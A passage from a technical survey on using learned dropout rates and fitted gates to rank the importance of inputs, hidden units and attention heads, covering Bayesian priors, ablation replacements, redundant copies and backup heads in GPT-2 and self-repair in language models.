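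The method resembles automatic relevance determination, an older Bayesian technique that gives each weight its own penalty and learns the strength of each penalty from the data. Many penalties grow without limit, which forces their weights to zero, and the remaining weights are treated as relevant. Molchanov and colleagues show that α plays nearly the same role in linear regression. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the best value for a weight is its ordinary least-squares value divided by 1 + α, or equivalently, multiplied by the keep probability. A weight with α = 20 shrinks to about a twentieth of its least-squares value. In *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018) later found that the two methods have similar objectives and give comparable results in practice.

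"Relevance" here means relevance to predicting the training data, and the learned rates also depend on the weights from which training starts. When trained on images with random labels, Molchanov and colleagues' method dropped every weight and made the same prediction for every image. When it started from a network that had already memorised the random labels, the method could keep the memorised solution, even though that solution scored worse on the method's own objective than having no weights at all. In larger networks trained from random weights, many weights reached high drop rates before they had learned anything useful. Molchanov and colleagues recommend starting from a trained network or introducing the divergence gradually.

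### What α measures

A short calculation shows how α combines a weight's importance with the amount of data. When α is small, the divergence is a constant minus ½ ln α, so it favours more noise. Noise also raises the training loss. If h measures how sharply the average loss curves upwards as the weight moves away from its best value, the total increase over N examples is about ½Nhαθ². The two pressures balance when

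α = 1 / (N h θ²).

By the same approximation, setting the weight to zero would raise the average loss by ½hθ². So α is inversely proportional to the product of this increase and the number of examples.

All the weights in a single fit share the same number of training examples, N, so a lower α means a larger estimated effect on the loss. Comparing α across fits is much less safe because α also depends on N. In a linear regression with inputs and noise of variance 1, a weight of 0.5 has an α of about 0.01 with 400 examples and 0.0001 with 40,000. A weight of 0.05 with 40,000 examples also has an α of about 0.01, although removing it would add only a hundredth as much to the squared error as removing the weight of 0.5.

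The same thing happens with significance tests. With enough patients, a drug trial can establish beyond doubt that a drug shortens a cold by ten minutes. The square root of 1/α is the size of the weight divided by its uncertainty, σ, so with enough data α can become tiny for a weight that hardly matters.

A weight can also be uncertain, and so have a high α, even though it matters a great deal on a few inputs. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest, with an outgoing weight of 1. Another unit always has an activation of 1, with an outgoing weight of 0.2. In linear regression, h is the mean square of the activation, so hθ² is 0.01 for the first weight and 0.04 for the second. The first weight therefore has an α four times as high. But when its unit is active, removing the first weight changes the output by 1, five times as much as removing the second. Whether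 the first weight should rank lower depends on whether we care about its average effect or its effect on the few inputs where its unit is active.

These formulas describe small changes to individual weights. Removing a weight entirely is a much larger change, and the curvature of the loss may differ over that range. A unit also has many weights, so ranking units by α requires either a rule for combining the weights' α values or a single noise variable shared by all of the unit's outgoing weights.

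### The disputed prior

Kingma and colleagues chose a prior that is uniform on the logarithm of a weight's size, so a weight is as likely to fall between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. With this prior, the divergence depends on α but not on the weight's average value, which makes training with a fixed α equivalent to ordinary Gaussian dropout. However, the prior's probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1, because each tenfold range of sizes gets the same share and there are infinitely many such ranges.

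Bayesian statisticians sometimes use such improper priors safely, because the data can still produce a proper posterior. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) proves that this generally fails for neural networks, developing an argument from the workshop paper *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017). A network usually gives the data some probability even when one of its weights is exactly zero. The posterior therefore keeps the prior's infinite mass around zero, so q has no proper posterior to approximate.

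Cutting off very small and very large weights doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends on where the cuts are. In an example with one weight and one observation, Hron and colleagues showed that the weight's average could go to zero, any chosen positive number or infinity, depending on how they widened the permitted range.

They suggest reading the method as penalised maximum likelihood, in the same category as the lasso, because the divergence still works as a penalty. It depends only on 1/(2α) and rises steadily as α falls. Without the Bayesian justification, anyone can make the penalty stronger or weaker. Kingma and colleagues had already got their best results by dividing the divergence by 3. In the small-α formula, this would also divide every α by 3 if the weights stayed the same. The weights would keep the same order by α, but a value of α would no longer correspond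 to a particular probability that a weight belongs in the network.

Others have tried to fix the prior. Kharitonov and colleagues' version of relevance determination eases some of the difficulties, and *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) replaces the improper prior with a proper two-level one. Maeda's approach avoids this problem because it places the prior on masks, which take only two values per unit.

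A proper prior still affects the rates. *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) puts a prior on each unit's keep probability that favours small values. In a layer of K units, the prior's average keep probability is c/(c + K), where c is a constant the user chooses. If c is 10, the average is 0.09 in a layer of 100 units and 0.01 in a layer of 1,000. An identical unit therefore needs stronger evidence to be kept in the wider layer.

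Lee and colleagues also argue that a rate shared by all inputs tends to make units carry generic information, because each unit's chance of being present is the same for every input. Their second version uses rates that depend on the input, as standout does.

### One rate for a whole layer

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) returned to masks over units and learned one dropout rate for each layer, using a smooth approximation to make the rates trainable. They aimed to estimate a network's uncertainty by drawing many masks at test time and measuring how much its predictions vary. The learned rates should fall as data accumulate, since the network should become more certain.

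Their objective includes a term that pulls each layer's drop rate towards 0.5. The strength of this pull is proportional to the number of units masked divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a layer has a drop rate of 0.1, so the odds of keeping a unit are 9 to 1. If we ignore the separate penalty on the weights and assume that the loss rises linearly with the drop rate, doubling the amount of data squares the odds to 81 to 1, a drop rate of about 0.01. If the loss stays just as sensitive to the rate, doubling the number of units instead reduces the odds to 3 to 1, a drop rate of 0.25.

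Gal and colleagues found that learned drop rates fell as the amount of training data grew. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on noisy points around the line y = 2x + 8. With 10 points, the drop rate was near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points from the same line, the rates were between 0.2 and 0.4. The rates also fell in a simulated robotics task, where an agent collected more data with each attempt to balance a pendulum on a cart. Because the weights were training too, the networks may also have come to use their layers differently.

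On MNIST, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on different amounts of data. The rates fell as the training set grew, reaching zero in the first two layers. In wider networks, the rates were higher everywhere except the first layer, where they stayed close to zero. Kingma and colleagues similarly found that small networks learned much lower rates than large ones. This result is easier to explain if a drop rate measures uncertainty as well as importance, because the same data leave more uncertainty about a larger set of weights.

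Some evidence suggests that the rates reflect the layers themselves. The second and third hidden layers in the MNIST network had the same size, prior and training data, but the rate fell to zero only in the second. In a large network for labelling road scenes, starting rates between 0.05 and 0.5 all led to similar final rates.

The input layer's drop rate, which always fell to essentially zero on a set of standard regression tasks, is harder to interpret. The network may have needed all its input variables, but the pull towards 0.5 was also weaker at the input, because these datasets had only 4 to 16 input variables, compared with 50 units in each hidden layer. As in Maeda's experiment, a single rate cannot show whether some of the variables were useless.

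### How data and priors can reverse a ranking

All the units in a layer share the same amount of data and usually the same prior, yet changing either can alter the order of their drop rates, not just their spread. This happens in the toy layer with units A, B, C and D, which adds 6 to the output if A or B is present and 4 if both C and D are. Suppose that each point of output adds 0.001 to the log-likelihood of every example, the weights are frozen, and each unit's keep probability follows the formula given earlier.

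| Examples | Prior keep probability | Drop rate of A and B | Drop rate of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.445 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

With 100 examples, A and B have slightly lower drop rates than C and D. With 500 examples, C and D have much lower rates than A and B. Reducing the prior keep probability to 0.25 gives A and B the lower rates again.

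The order changes because C contributes more than A only when the other units are usually present, and more data or a prior that more strongly favors keeping units makes them present more often. Any report of a ranking based on Bayesian drop rates therefore needs to include the number of examples and the prior, since changing either can reverse the ranking in the same frozen network.

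## Fitting drop rates to a finished network

Freezing the network before fitting the rates keeps its weights from adapting to the masks. A low rate therefore can't make the network depend on a feature, as it can when the rates are learned during training. *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, by Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg, describes a simple method of this kind that ranks the input variables of a trained network. The same method works on hidden units if the masks multiply their activations instead of the inputs.

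### The procedure

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each input variable its own keep probability p, starting at 0.5.
3. For each training example, draw a mask, multiply the inputs by it and compute the loss. The loss is the error in predicting the true label, plus a keep penalty λ for every input the mask keeps.
4. Adjust the keep probabilities to lower the loss. Raise λ steadily from 0 to its final value over the first 30 epochs.
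5. After 100 to 400 epochs, depending on the dataset, rank the inputs from the lowest drop rate to the highest.

On average, then, the fit minimises

E[ℓ(z)] + λ Σ pⱼ,

where ℓ(z) is the prediction loss with mask z, and the sum of the keep probabilities is the average number of inputs kept. λ starts at 0 so that the penalty doesn't push inputs out before the fit has had time to find out which ones matter.

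Chang and colleagues took the method from Maeda's Bayesian dropout but replaced the divergence from a prior with the keep penalty, to avoid choosing a prior. They chose λ by cross-validation, comparing several values on held-out examples, and ended up with values from 0.001 to 1 across their seven main datasets. They call the fitted number θ the dropout rate, but in their formulas θ is the probability of keeping an input, so the input with the highest θ ranks first.

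### Making the masks adjustable

A mask of zeros and ones gives the fitting algorithm no useful gradient for adjusting the drop rates. To keep an input with probability p, the computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and keeps the input if u is above 1 − p. A tiny change in p usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either.

The concrete relaxation, which Gal, Hron and Kendall also used for their layer-wide rates, replaces this sharp rule with a smooth one:

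z = σ([ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(u / (1 − u))] / t).

The temperature t controls how closely z approximates a real mask. With p = 0.5 and t = 1, z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 80% of draws lie between 0.1 and 0.9. At t = 0.1, which Chang and colleagues used throughout, only about 11% do. Most draws are then close to 0 or 1, but for any given u, z still rises smoothly with p.

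These masks never reach exactly 0, so a dropped unit always passes on a little of its signal. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) fixes this with the hard-concrete gate, which stretches z to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The paper trains the gates together with the weights to prune networks, but the gates also work on a frozen network.

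A hard-concrete gate has more than one number that could be read as its keep probability. If p = 0.5 in the formula and t = 2/3, the value Louizos and colleagues used, the gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17% and somewhere between in the rest. The keep penalty applies to the 83% chance of not being 0, while the finished model uses a fixed gate value of 0.5. A drop rate from such a gate could therefore mean 0.5 or 0.17. Gates with the same settings rank in the same order by either number, but the values are not comparable with ordinary dropout rates.

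Some recent work avoids smooth masks. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses the same method as Kubo and colleagues to fit gates to the attention heads of frozen language models. The method uses mask values of exactly 0 or 1, and a smooth curve only to work out how to adjust the gates. Louizos and colleagues point out that this gives biased gradient estimates because it ignores the jump between 0 and 1.

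### Labels or the network's own outputs

Chang and colleagues measure the loss against the true labels, so their rates show which inputs help this network predict correctly. To measure reliance, the loss should compare the masked network's output with the full network's output, whether or not either is correct.

The same unit can get one of the highest drop rates with one target and one of the lowest with the other. For example, if drop rates are fitted to the digit classifier that relies on smudges, using images where smudges are unrelated to the digit, fitting to the true labels drops a smudge detector, while fitting to the network's own outputs keeps it.

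Researchers use both targets for language models. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit gates to attention heads using the actual next words in a text as the target. Some heads make those words less likely, and the fit turns them down. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the model's own predictions instead. They give the example of a model that works out a good answer and then adds noise that neither helps nor harms on average. A fit to the labels could discard the part that adds the noise, even though it changes the model's answers.

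Li and Janson also have a practical reason to use the model's own predictions, which contain much more information per example. A text supplies one actual next word at each point, whereas the model gives a probability for every possible next word. Using these predictions also prevents a masked network from scoring better than the full one, which can happen with labels if the full model gives up some accuracy on one kind of text to do better on others. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat the two aims as equally valid and score them separately in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a task.

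### What replaces a dropped unit

Dropout replaces a unit with zero. Chang and colleagues scaled their continuous inputs to have a mean of 0, so zero was also the average value. A hidden unit, however, may never normally output zero. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9.9 and 10.1 and its outgoing weight is 1. Setting the unit to zero shifts the next layer's input by about 10, but setting it to 10 shifts that input by at most 0.1. A fit that uses zeros will probably keep this unit, although it carries almost no information about the network's input.

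Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement into deletion, the loss of information the unit carried, and spoofing, the effect of false information in the replacement. Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common inputs and depends entirely on one unit to do so. If the unit's information is missing, the sensible output is a probability of 0.5 for each input, and the loss is 0.69. If the unit's value is copied from the other input, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

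To keep spoofing as small as possible, the method replaces the unit with a constant fitted to minimize the loss while the rest of the network stays the same. No other replacement that ignores the input gives a lower average loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. If the output depends linearly on the unit and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the unit's mean. Otherwise, the mean can be a poor choice.

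Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2 small, removing its 144 attention heads and 12 other blocks one at a time. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. The table's last column compares each method's ordering of the components with that from a more careful replacement, which copies each component's value from the same sentence with different names.

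| Replacement | Median ratio of the fitted constant's loss to this replacement's loss | Rank correlation with the matched-sentence ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Value from a random sentence | 18% | 0.83 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the zero itself rather than from the missing information. The choice of replacement changed the order of the components as well as the size of the effects, so a drop-rate ranking that uses zeros could differ considerably from one that uses another replacement. The matched sentences also cause some spoofing, so they are an imperfect standard, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer zeros.

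Zero is a better replacement value for a dropped unit if the network was trained with dropout on the same units, because later layers have learned to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson accept this but expect such training to spread each computation across more units, which would make it harder to locate.

The constants that replace removed units can be fitted at the same time as the drop rates. Li and Janson start each constant at the unit's mean and update it only on passes that remove the unit completely, because a value that works well when blended with the real activation may be a poor substitute for it. The best constants also depend on which other units are missing, so Li and Janson refit the constants after choosing the final set.

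This fitting might give the network a new way to do the task. To check, Li and Janson fitted constants around random sets of connections roughly as large as the set they had selected. The average loss was 2.72 for the random sets and 0.18 for the selected one, so fitting constants was not enough to make an arbitrary part of the model perform the task. They acknowledge that fitted constants may still bring out mechanisms that the full model doesn't normally use.

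### What the fitted rate measures

Hold every other keep probability fixed and vary p for one unit. Let L₁ be the average loss when the mask keeps the unit and L₀ the average loss when it drops it, both averaged over the masks of the other units. Because the masks are independent, changing p has no effect on L₁ or L₀. The quantity to minimise is therefore

pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀ + λp + terms that don't involve p.

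This is linear in p with slope λ − g, where g = L₀ − L₁ is how much keeping the unit reduces the average loss, given the other units' current rates. Li and Janson derive the same slope for the connections in a network.

A sloping line over a range is lowest at one end, so the best keep probability is 1 if g is greater than λ and 0 if g is less than λ. If they are equal, every keep probability is equally good. Starting from any best set of rates, we can go through the units one at a time and move each keep probability to 0 or 1, whichever is better, without raising the objective. The fit therefore always has a solution in which every drop rate is 0 or 1.

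Fitted drop rates can hide differences in importance between inputs, even in a linear model. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of independent inputs with mean 0, and the loss is the squared difference from the full model's output. Dropping an input with weight w and variance σ² adds a = w²σ² to the average loss, regardless of which other inputs are dropped. The fit keeps every input with a greater than λ and drops the rest. With λ = 0.5, inputs with a = 4 and a = 1 both get a drop rate of 0, although dropping the first adds four times as much to the loss.

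An entropy term makes the rates graded. The entropy of a keep probability, H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. If the fit also subtracts τH for each unit, where τ is a positive number, then in the linear model the best keep probability is

p = σ((a − λ) / τ).

| Effect of dropping the input, a | Keep probability, τ = 0 | Keep probability, τ = 0.1 | Keep probability, τ = 1 |
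|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

All columns use λ = 0.5. The same formula holds in any network if g, computed at the fitted rates, replaces a. In Bayesian dropout over masks, the divergence supplies the entropy term, and the earlier formula applies with τ equal to one over the number of training examples. When Chang and colleagues replaced the divergence with a keep penalty, they removed the entropy term along with the prior. In an appendix, Louizos and colleagues advise keeping the divergence if the aim is to learn how uncertain each gate is.

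### When the order of the rates means something

If the objective includes an entropy term and the fit has converged, units with lower drop rates contribute more on average over masks drawn from the fitted rates.

Without an entropy term, we can order the units by repeating the fit with larger and larger penalties and noting the value of λ at which each unit drops out. In the linear model, this value is exactly a. Chang and colleagues recommended the same approach in principle for a rival method that penalizes each input's weight, but rejected it because it would need hundreds of settings. In a nonlinear network, the value of λ at which a unit drops out depends on which others have already dropped out.

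A single fit with only a keep penalty gives two groups, the kept and the dropped. Any finer order depends on the path the optimizer took and where it stopped. In the linear model with plain gradient descent, the order is still correct. All the inputs start at the same value, and those with a larger a move towards 1 faster or towards 0 more slowly, so their values stay higher until rounding hides the difference. But Chang and colleagues used Adam, an algorithm that divides each step by the typical size of recent slopes. The speed then depends partly on how consistently an input helps from one batch to the next, not only on how much it helps.

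Smooth masks can also produce middling rates. The straight-line argument assumes masks of zeros and ones, but a smooth mask can also leave units partly on, and the fit can settle on those partial values. Li and Janson compared two fitting methods on the connections of GPT-2. Their own method, which estimates g directly, usually keeps or drops a connection completely. Sometimes it instead mixes the real value with the replacement in a random proportion and measures how quickly the loss changes with that proportion. The average of this slope over all proportions equals the difference in loss between keeping and dropping the connection.

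With this method, nearly all the keep probabilities went to 0 or 1, as the derivation predicts. With hard-concrete gates, many connections still had intermediate values after 10,000 batches, and including some of them in the final set generally made no difference to performance. An intermediate rate from those gates meant that the fit had not determined whether to keep the connection, not that the connection was moderately important.

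### Where the fit starts

Because g depends on the other units' rates, different starting rates can lead to different answers. In the toy layer, A or B adds 6 to the output and C and D together add 4. Suppose each point of output lowers the loss by 1, and λ is 2.5 from the beginning.

| | All keep probabilities start at 0.5 | All start at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial g for A and for B | 3 | 0.06 |
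| Initial g for C and for D | 2 | 3.96 |
| What happens to C and D | Dropped | Kept |

The fit eventually keeps one of A and B from either start, provided they differ at least slightly. C and D together add 4 points, but the penalty for keeping both is 5, so dropping both is better. The fit that starts near 1 doesn't reach that solution, because dropping only one of them loses all 4 points and reduces the penalty by only 2.5. It stops at a set of rates that no change to a single unit can improve.

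Either start is valid, though the higher one is closer to how the network normally runs. Among published methods, Chang and colleagues start at 0.5, Li and Janson at 0.73, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* at 0.99. Raising λ gradually can act like a high start, since most rates climb while the penalty is small. A fit that starts at 0.5 and raises λ slowly enough would therefore keep C and D.

### Choosing λ

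A unit is kept if keeping it lowers the loss by more than λ on average, so λ should be set in the same units as the loss. A value suited to squared error may make no sense for a classifier. Chang and colleagues compared several values on Support2, a dataset of hospital patients. Most drop rates were high when λ was large, and all were close to 0 when it was too small. They conclude that choosing a suitable value is crucial, but they do not report whether the inputs kept the same order as λ changed.

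Cross-validation is a reasonable way to choose λ if the aim is good predictions from few inputs. No value is correct for measuring reliance, because λ only sets how small an effect we ignore. Some researchers instead fix a quantity that is easier to interpret. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* limits how much the loss may rise and looks for a small set of heads that stays within that limit. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) fixes the number of heads and learns which ones to choose. Either choice makes it easier to compare two networks, but neither ranks the heads within the chosen set.

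### How well the rates ranked input variables

Chang and colleagues tested the ranking on simulated data where the correct ranking was known. The data had 40 independent inputs and 10,000 samples. In one dataset, the target was the sum of the first 20 inputs, with each input randomly left out of the sum at a rate that ranged from 0% of samples for input 1 to 95% for input 20. In the other, the target was the sum of ten products, each of two inputs, with later products left out more often. The remaining 20 inputs were noise in both datasets.

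They compared the ranking by drop rate with two simpler methods. One replaces a single input with its mean and measures the rise in loss, and the other shuffles that input's values between samples. The score is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for two identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Sum, all 40 inputs | Products, all 40 inputs | Sum, top 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop rates | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.920 |
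| Replace one input by its mean | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.860 |
| Shuffle one input | 0.931 | 0.900 | 0.820 |

The scores for all 40 inputs understate how well the methods rank the useful ones. The 20 noise inputs are tied for last place in the true order, so a method that gives them slightly different values would score only about 0.936 even if it ranked the useful inputs perfectly. All three methods are close to this limit, so the simulation shows little difference between them. Among the top five inputs, swapping two neighbours lowers the score by 0.1, which is more than the drop rates' lead over the mean.

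The simulation was also easy for methods that remove one input at a time, because setting either member of a pair to zero makes the whole product zero. It did not include harder cases, such as duplicate inputs or effects that need three or more inputs.

The drop rates scored 0.998 on the 20 useful inputs of the sum. An all-or-nothing solution would divide those inputs into two tied groups and score at most 0.87. The order must therefore have come from differences between the rates that would have disappeared if the fit had reached such a solution.

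The settings for the products lead to the same conclusion. Removing the strongest pair raises the average squared error by about 1, while keeping both of its inputs adds 2 to the penalty because λ was 1, so the best solution under the printed formula is to drop everything. Either the code scaled the penalty differently, or the ranking recorded which keep probabilities fell most slowly. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can produce a good ranking, but not that a good ranking minimises its objective.

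Chang and colleagues then used four real datasets to predict deaths in hospital, identify particles, estimate when songs were released, and predict how often people share news articles. These datasets have no known true order of inputs to compare with, so they measured how well a network predicts using only the top-ranked inputs. In the zero-out test, they set all the other inputs to zero in the original network. In the retrain test, they trained a new network on the top-ranked inputs alone.

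In the zero-out test, the drop rates did as well as or better than the other methods overall, with the clearest advantage on the songs, the largest dataset. They did slightly worse than some rivals on two datasets when only one or two inputs remained. We would expect this pattern from a method that looks for a good combination of inputs rather than the best single input. The test also resembles the fitting procedure, since both set inputs to zero and measure accuracy against the true labels, which gives drop rates an advantage over methods designed for other purposes.

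The drop rates matched or beat the other methods in the retrain test, which covered three of the datasets. This is evidence that the top-ranked inputs are useful for the task, not that the original network relied on them. Drop rates also did better than replacement by the mean on a network that predicted deaths from 48 hours of intensive-care records. This network was recurrent, meaning it processes a sequence one step at a time.

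Five runs with different random seeds on Support2 gave nearly the same drop rates for all 47 variables. This agreement shows that the randomness of the fit had little effect, but a biased procedure can also give the same answer every time. The text gives λ as 0.01 for this test, but the figure's caption gives 0.1.

### Tests on hidden units

All these experiments ranked inputs. Hidden units differ from inputs because the network learns what they represent, their functions often overlap, and their correct ranking is unknown.

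In the most direct test, Nam and colleagues fitted a gate between 0 and 1 to every attention head in four frozen Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each gate scales its head's output by a fixed amount rather than dropping it at random, so the straight-line argument doesn't apply. A gate near 1 could mean that the model relies on the head, or that the head does nothing and lowering its gate wouldn't have improved the fit. To separate these cases, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0.

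| Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Role of the head |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Helps the task |
| High | Low | Has little effect |
| Low | Low | Harms the task |

The next test switched heads on and off in order of their scores. Removing the heads scored as most helpful made the correct text less likely, removing those scored as harmful made it more likely, and removing those scored as having little effect changed almost nothing. The scores therefore predicted the direction of the effect. The test does not show whether a head with a score of 0.9 matters more than one with 0.6.

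The roles were much less stable than the input rates. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten seeds and counted the heads that scored at least 0.5 as helpful.

| Task | Helpful with every seed | Helpful with at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% of heads | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

The ranges cover the four models. Comparing the heads that qualify in every seed with those that qualify in any seed exaggerates the disagreement, because a head that stays near 0.5 will fall on both sides in ten attempts. But the gap on syntax is so large that borderline heads probably don't explain all of it. Nam and colleagues suggest that the models contain many overlapping groups of heads, any of which is enough for the task. If so, a single fit finds one group that works, and a head with a high drop rate may still be useful to the model.

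Other tests on hidden parts compare a selected set with random ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* learned masks that selected between 2.8% and 4.2% of the heads in three models, then replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from another run. This changed the models' reports about their own internal states more than replacing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Li and Janson's selected set of connections also did far better than random sets. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, methods that fit masks were among the best at locating the parts of a model that perform a task.

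Fitted masks can therefore find hidden parts that matter as a group. Ranking units by drop rate would also require evidence that, among the units a fit keeps, those with lower rates have larger effects when removed. None of these studies reports that comparison.

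## Checking for redundant units and backups

If two units are redundant, keeping one helps only when the other is dropped, so the best drop rate for each depends on the other's. A frozen network with three units is enough to show what happens when we fit drop rates to such a pair.

### Two copies of one unit

Removing unit a raises the network's error by 1. Units b₁ and b₂ are copies of each other, so removing either one alone does not change the error, but removing both raises it by 1. The network relies on the information in the copies as much as on unit a.

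With a keep penalty of 0.2, the fit minimises

(1 − pₐ) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + 0.2(pₐ + p₁ + p₂).

The total is the sum of the average harm from losing a, the average harm from losing both copies at once, and the penalty for keeping units. Raising pₐ always raises the total, so a ends up with a drop rate of 0. For b₁, the effect depends on the other copy's drop rate, p₂. A small increase in p₁ changes the total by p₂ − 0.8 times that increase, so the total falls when p₂ is below 0.8 and rises when it is above.

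If both copies start at 0.5, their keep probabilities rise together and slow down as they approach 0.8, where both slopes are zero. This point is a saddle, where the total is lowest if the two probabilities move together but highest if one rises while the other falls. Any small difference between them therefore grows until one probability is 1 and the other is 0. The copies then add 0.2 to the total, compared with 0.36 at the saddle.

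The table follows plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, when b₁ starts at 0.5005 and b₂ at 0.4995.

| Step | Drop rate of a | Drop rate of b₁ | Drop rate of b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 600 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At step 300, the copies b₁ and b₂ appear to matter about equally, and less than a. At step 1,000, b₁ appears to matter as much as a, and b₂ appears useless. In a real fit, the random masks create the initial difference between the copies, so a new seed can swap which one appears useless.

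The equal rates at step 300 mostly reflect the penalty, so they aren't a good measure either. When losing both copies raises the loss by 1, the drop rate at the balance point is simply λ, so a penalty of 0.4 would keep both drop rates near 0.4. With k copies, the balance point rises to λ^(1/(k−1)), which for λ = 0.2 gives 0.45 with three copies and 0.84 with ten. Each of the ten would look almost worthless, although losing all of them raises the loss as much as losing a.

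An entropy term, which favours drop rates near 0.5, can remove the saddle if it is strong enough. With τ = 0.25, every start leads to a drop rate of 0.35 for each copy and 0.04 for a, so the copies still look less important than a. With τ = 0.1, the copies' drop rates split again, to 0.00 and 0.88.

We can add a fourth unit, c, that does nothing. Without an entropy term, its drop rate goes to 1, the same as the losing copy's. So a high fitted rate can mean either that a unit is idle or that it is a spare.

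### Backup heads in GPT-2

Trained networks contain backup components. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the task that Li and Janson later used, in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence about two people and completes it with the right name. They measured performance by how far the logit (the model's raw score) of the right name exceeded that of the other name. This gap averaged 3.56. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copied the right name to the output.

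To check for duplicates, Wang and colleagues removed all three heads at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about other people. The gap shrank by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the researchers labelled the eight with the most direct influence as backup name movers. Before the removal, only four of these behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two tended to follow the wrong name.

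Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment of removing the name movers, using their own prompts. The gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups already contributed 0.57 to the gap directly in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the removal. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

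Removing heads one at a time would have missed most of this. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads by the effect of removing each alone, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best attribution method they tried on the intact model reached 67%. They also prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can give identical results on every measurement of a single unit in the intact network, as b₂ and c do if we remove only one unit at a time.

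Fitted drop rates have an advantage in finding backups because random masks remove many units together. At the start of the three-unit fit, keeping b₂ helps in the half of the masks that remove b₁, while keeping c never helps. Once b₁ is always present, the fit no longer distinguishes b₂ from c.

Which heads count as spares also depends on the text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that some backup heads copy names on ordinary text even when the name movers are intact. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts can look redundant when we test only a narrow range of the model's behavior. A head with a high drop rate on one kind of sentence may therefore be essential on another.

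### Repair without a spare

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same behaviour, known as self-repair, in several families of language model on ordinary text. For each head, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is how much the head itself adds to the correct next word's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the head's output with its output on another text. If a head adds 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

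When many of the heads in the later layers were removed, the rest of the model compensated to some degree, but usually not fully, and the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect did not predict at all how much damage removing the head would do.

When an attention head is removed, normalisation can offset part of the loss without any backup head. A language model adds up its components' outputs and normalises the total by dividing it by a measure of its size. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor about 2% smaller. The remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, so the logit falls by only 0.2 even though no other head has compensated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct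 effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

How often the divisor shrinks also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the words where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the replacement was output from other text, 99% when it was the head's average output and 100% when it was zero. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been helping. Drop-rate fits normally use zeros, which may make heads look more dispensable than they are. Holding the divisor at its original value during the fit would remove this source of error.

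Another kind of repair happens when a later component partly cancels a head's effect. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds some amount to a logit and a later component subtracts 70% of it. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so if the head added 1, the logit falls by only 0.3. The table compares this case with a pair of copies.

| | Two copies | Head and counterweight |
|---|---|---|
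| Output lost when the first unit goes | 0 | 0.3 |
| Output lost when the second unit goes | 0 | −0.7 (the output rises) |
| Output lost when both go | 1 | 0.3 |

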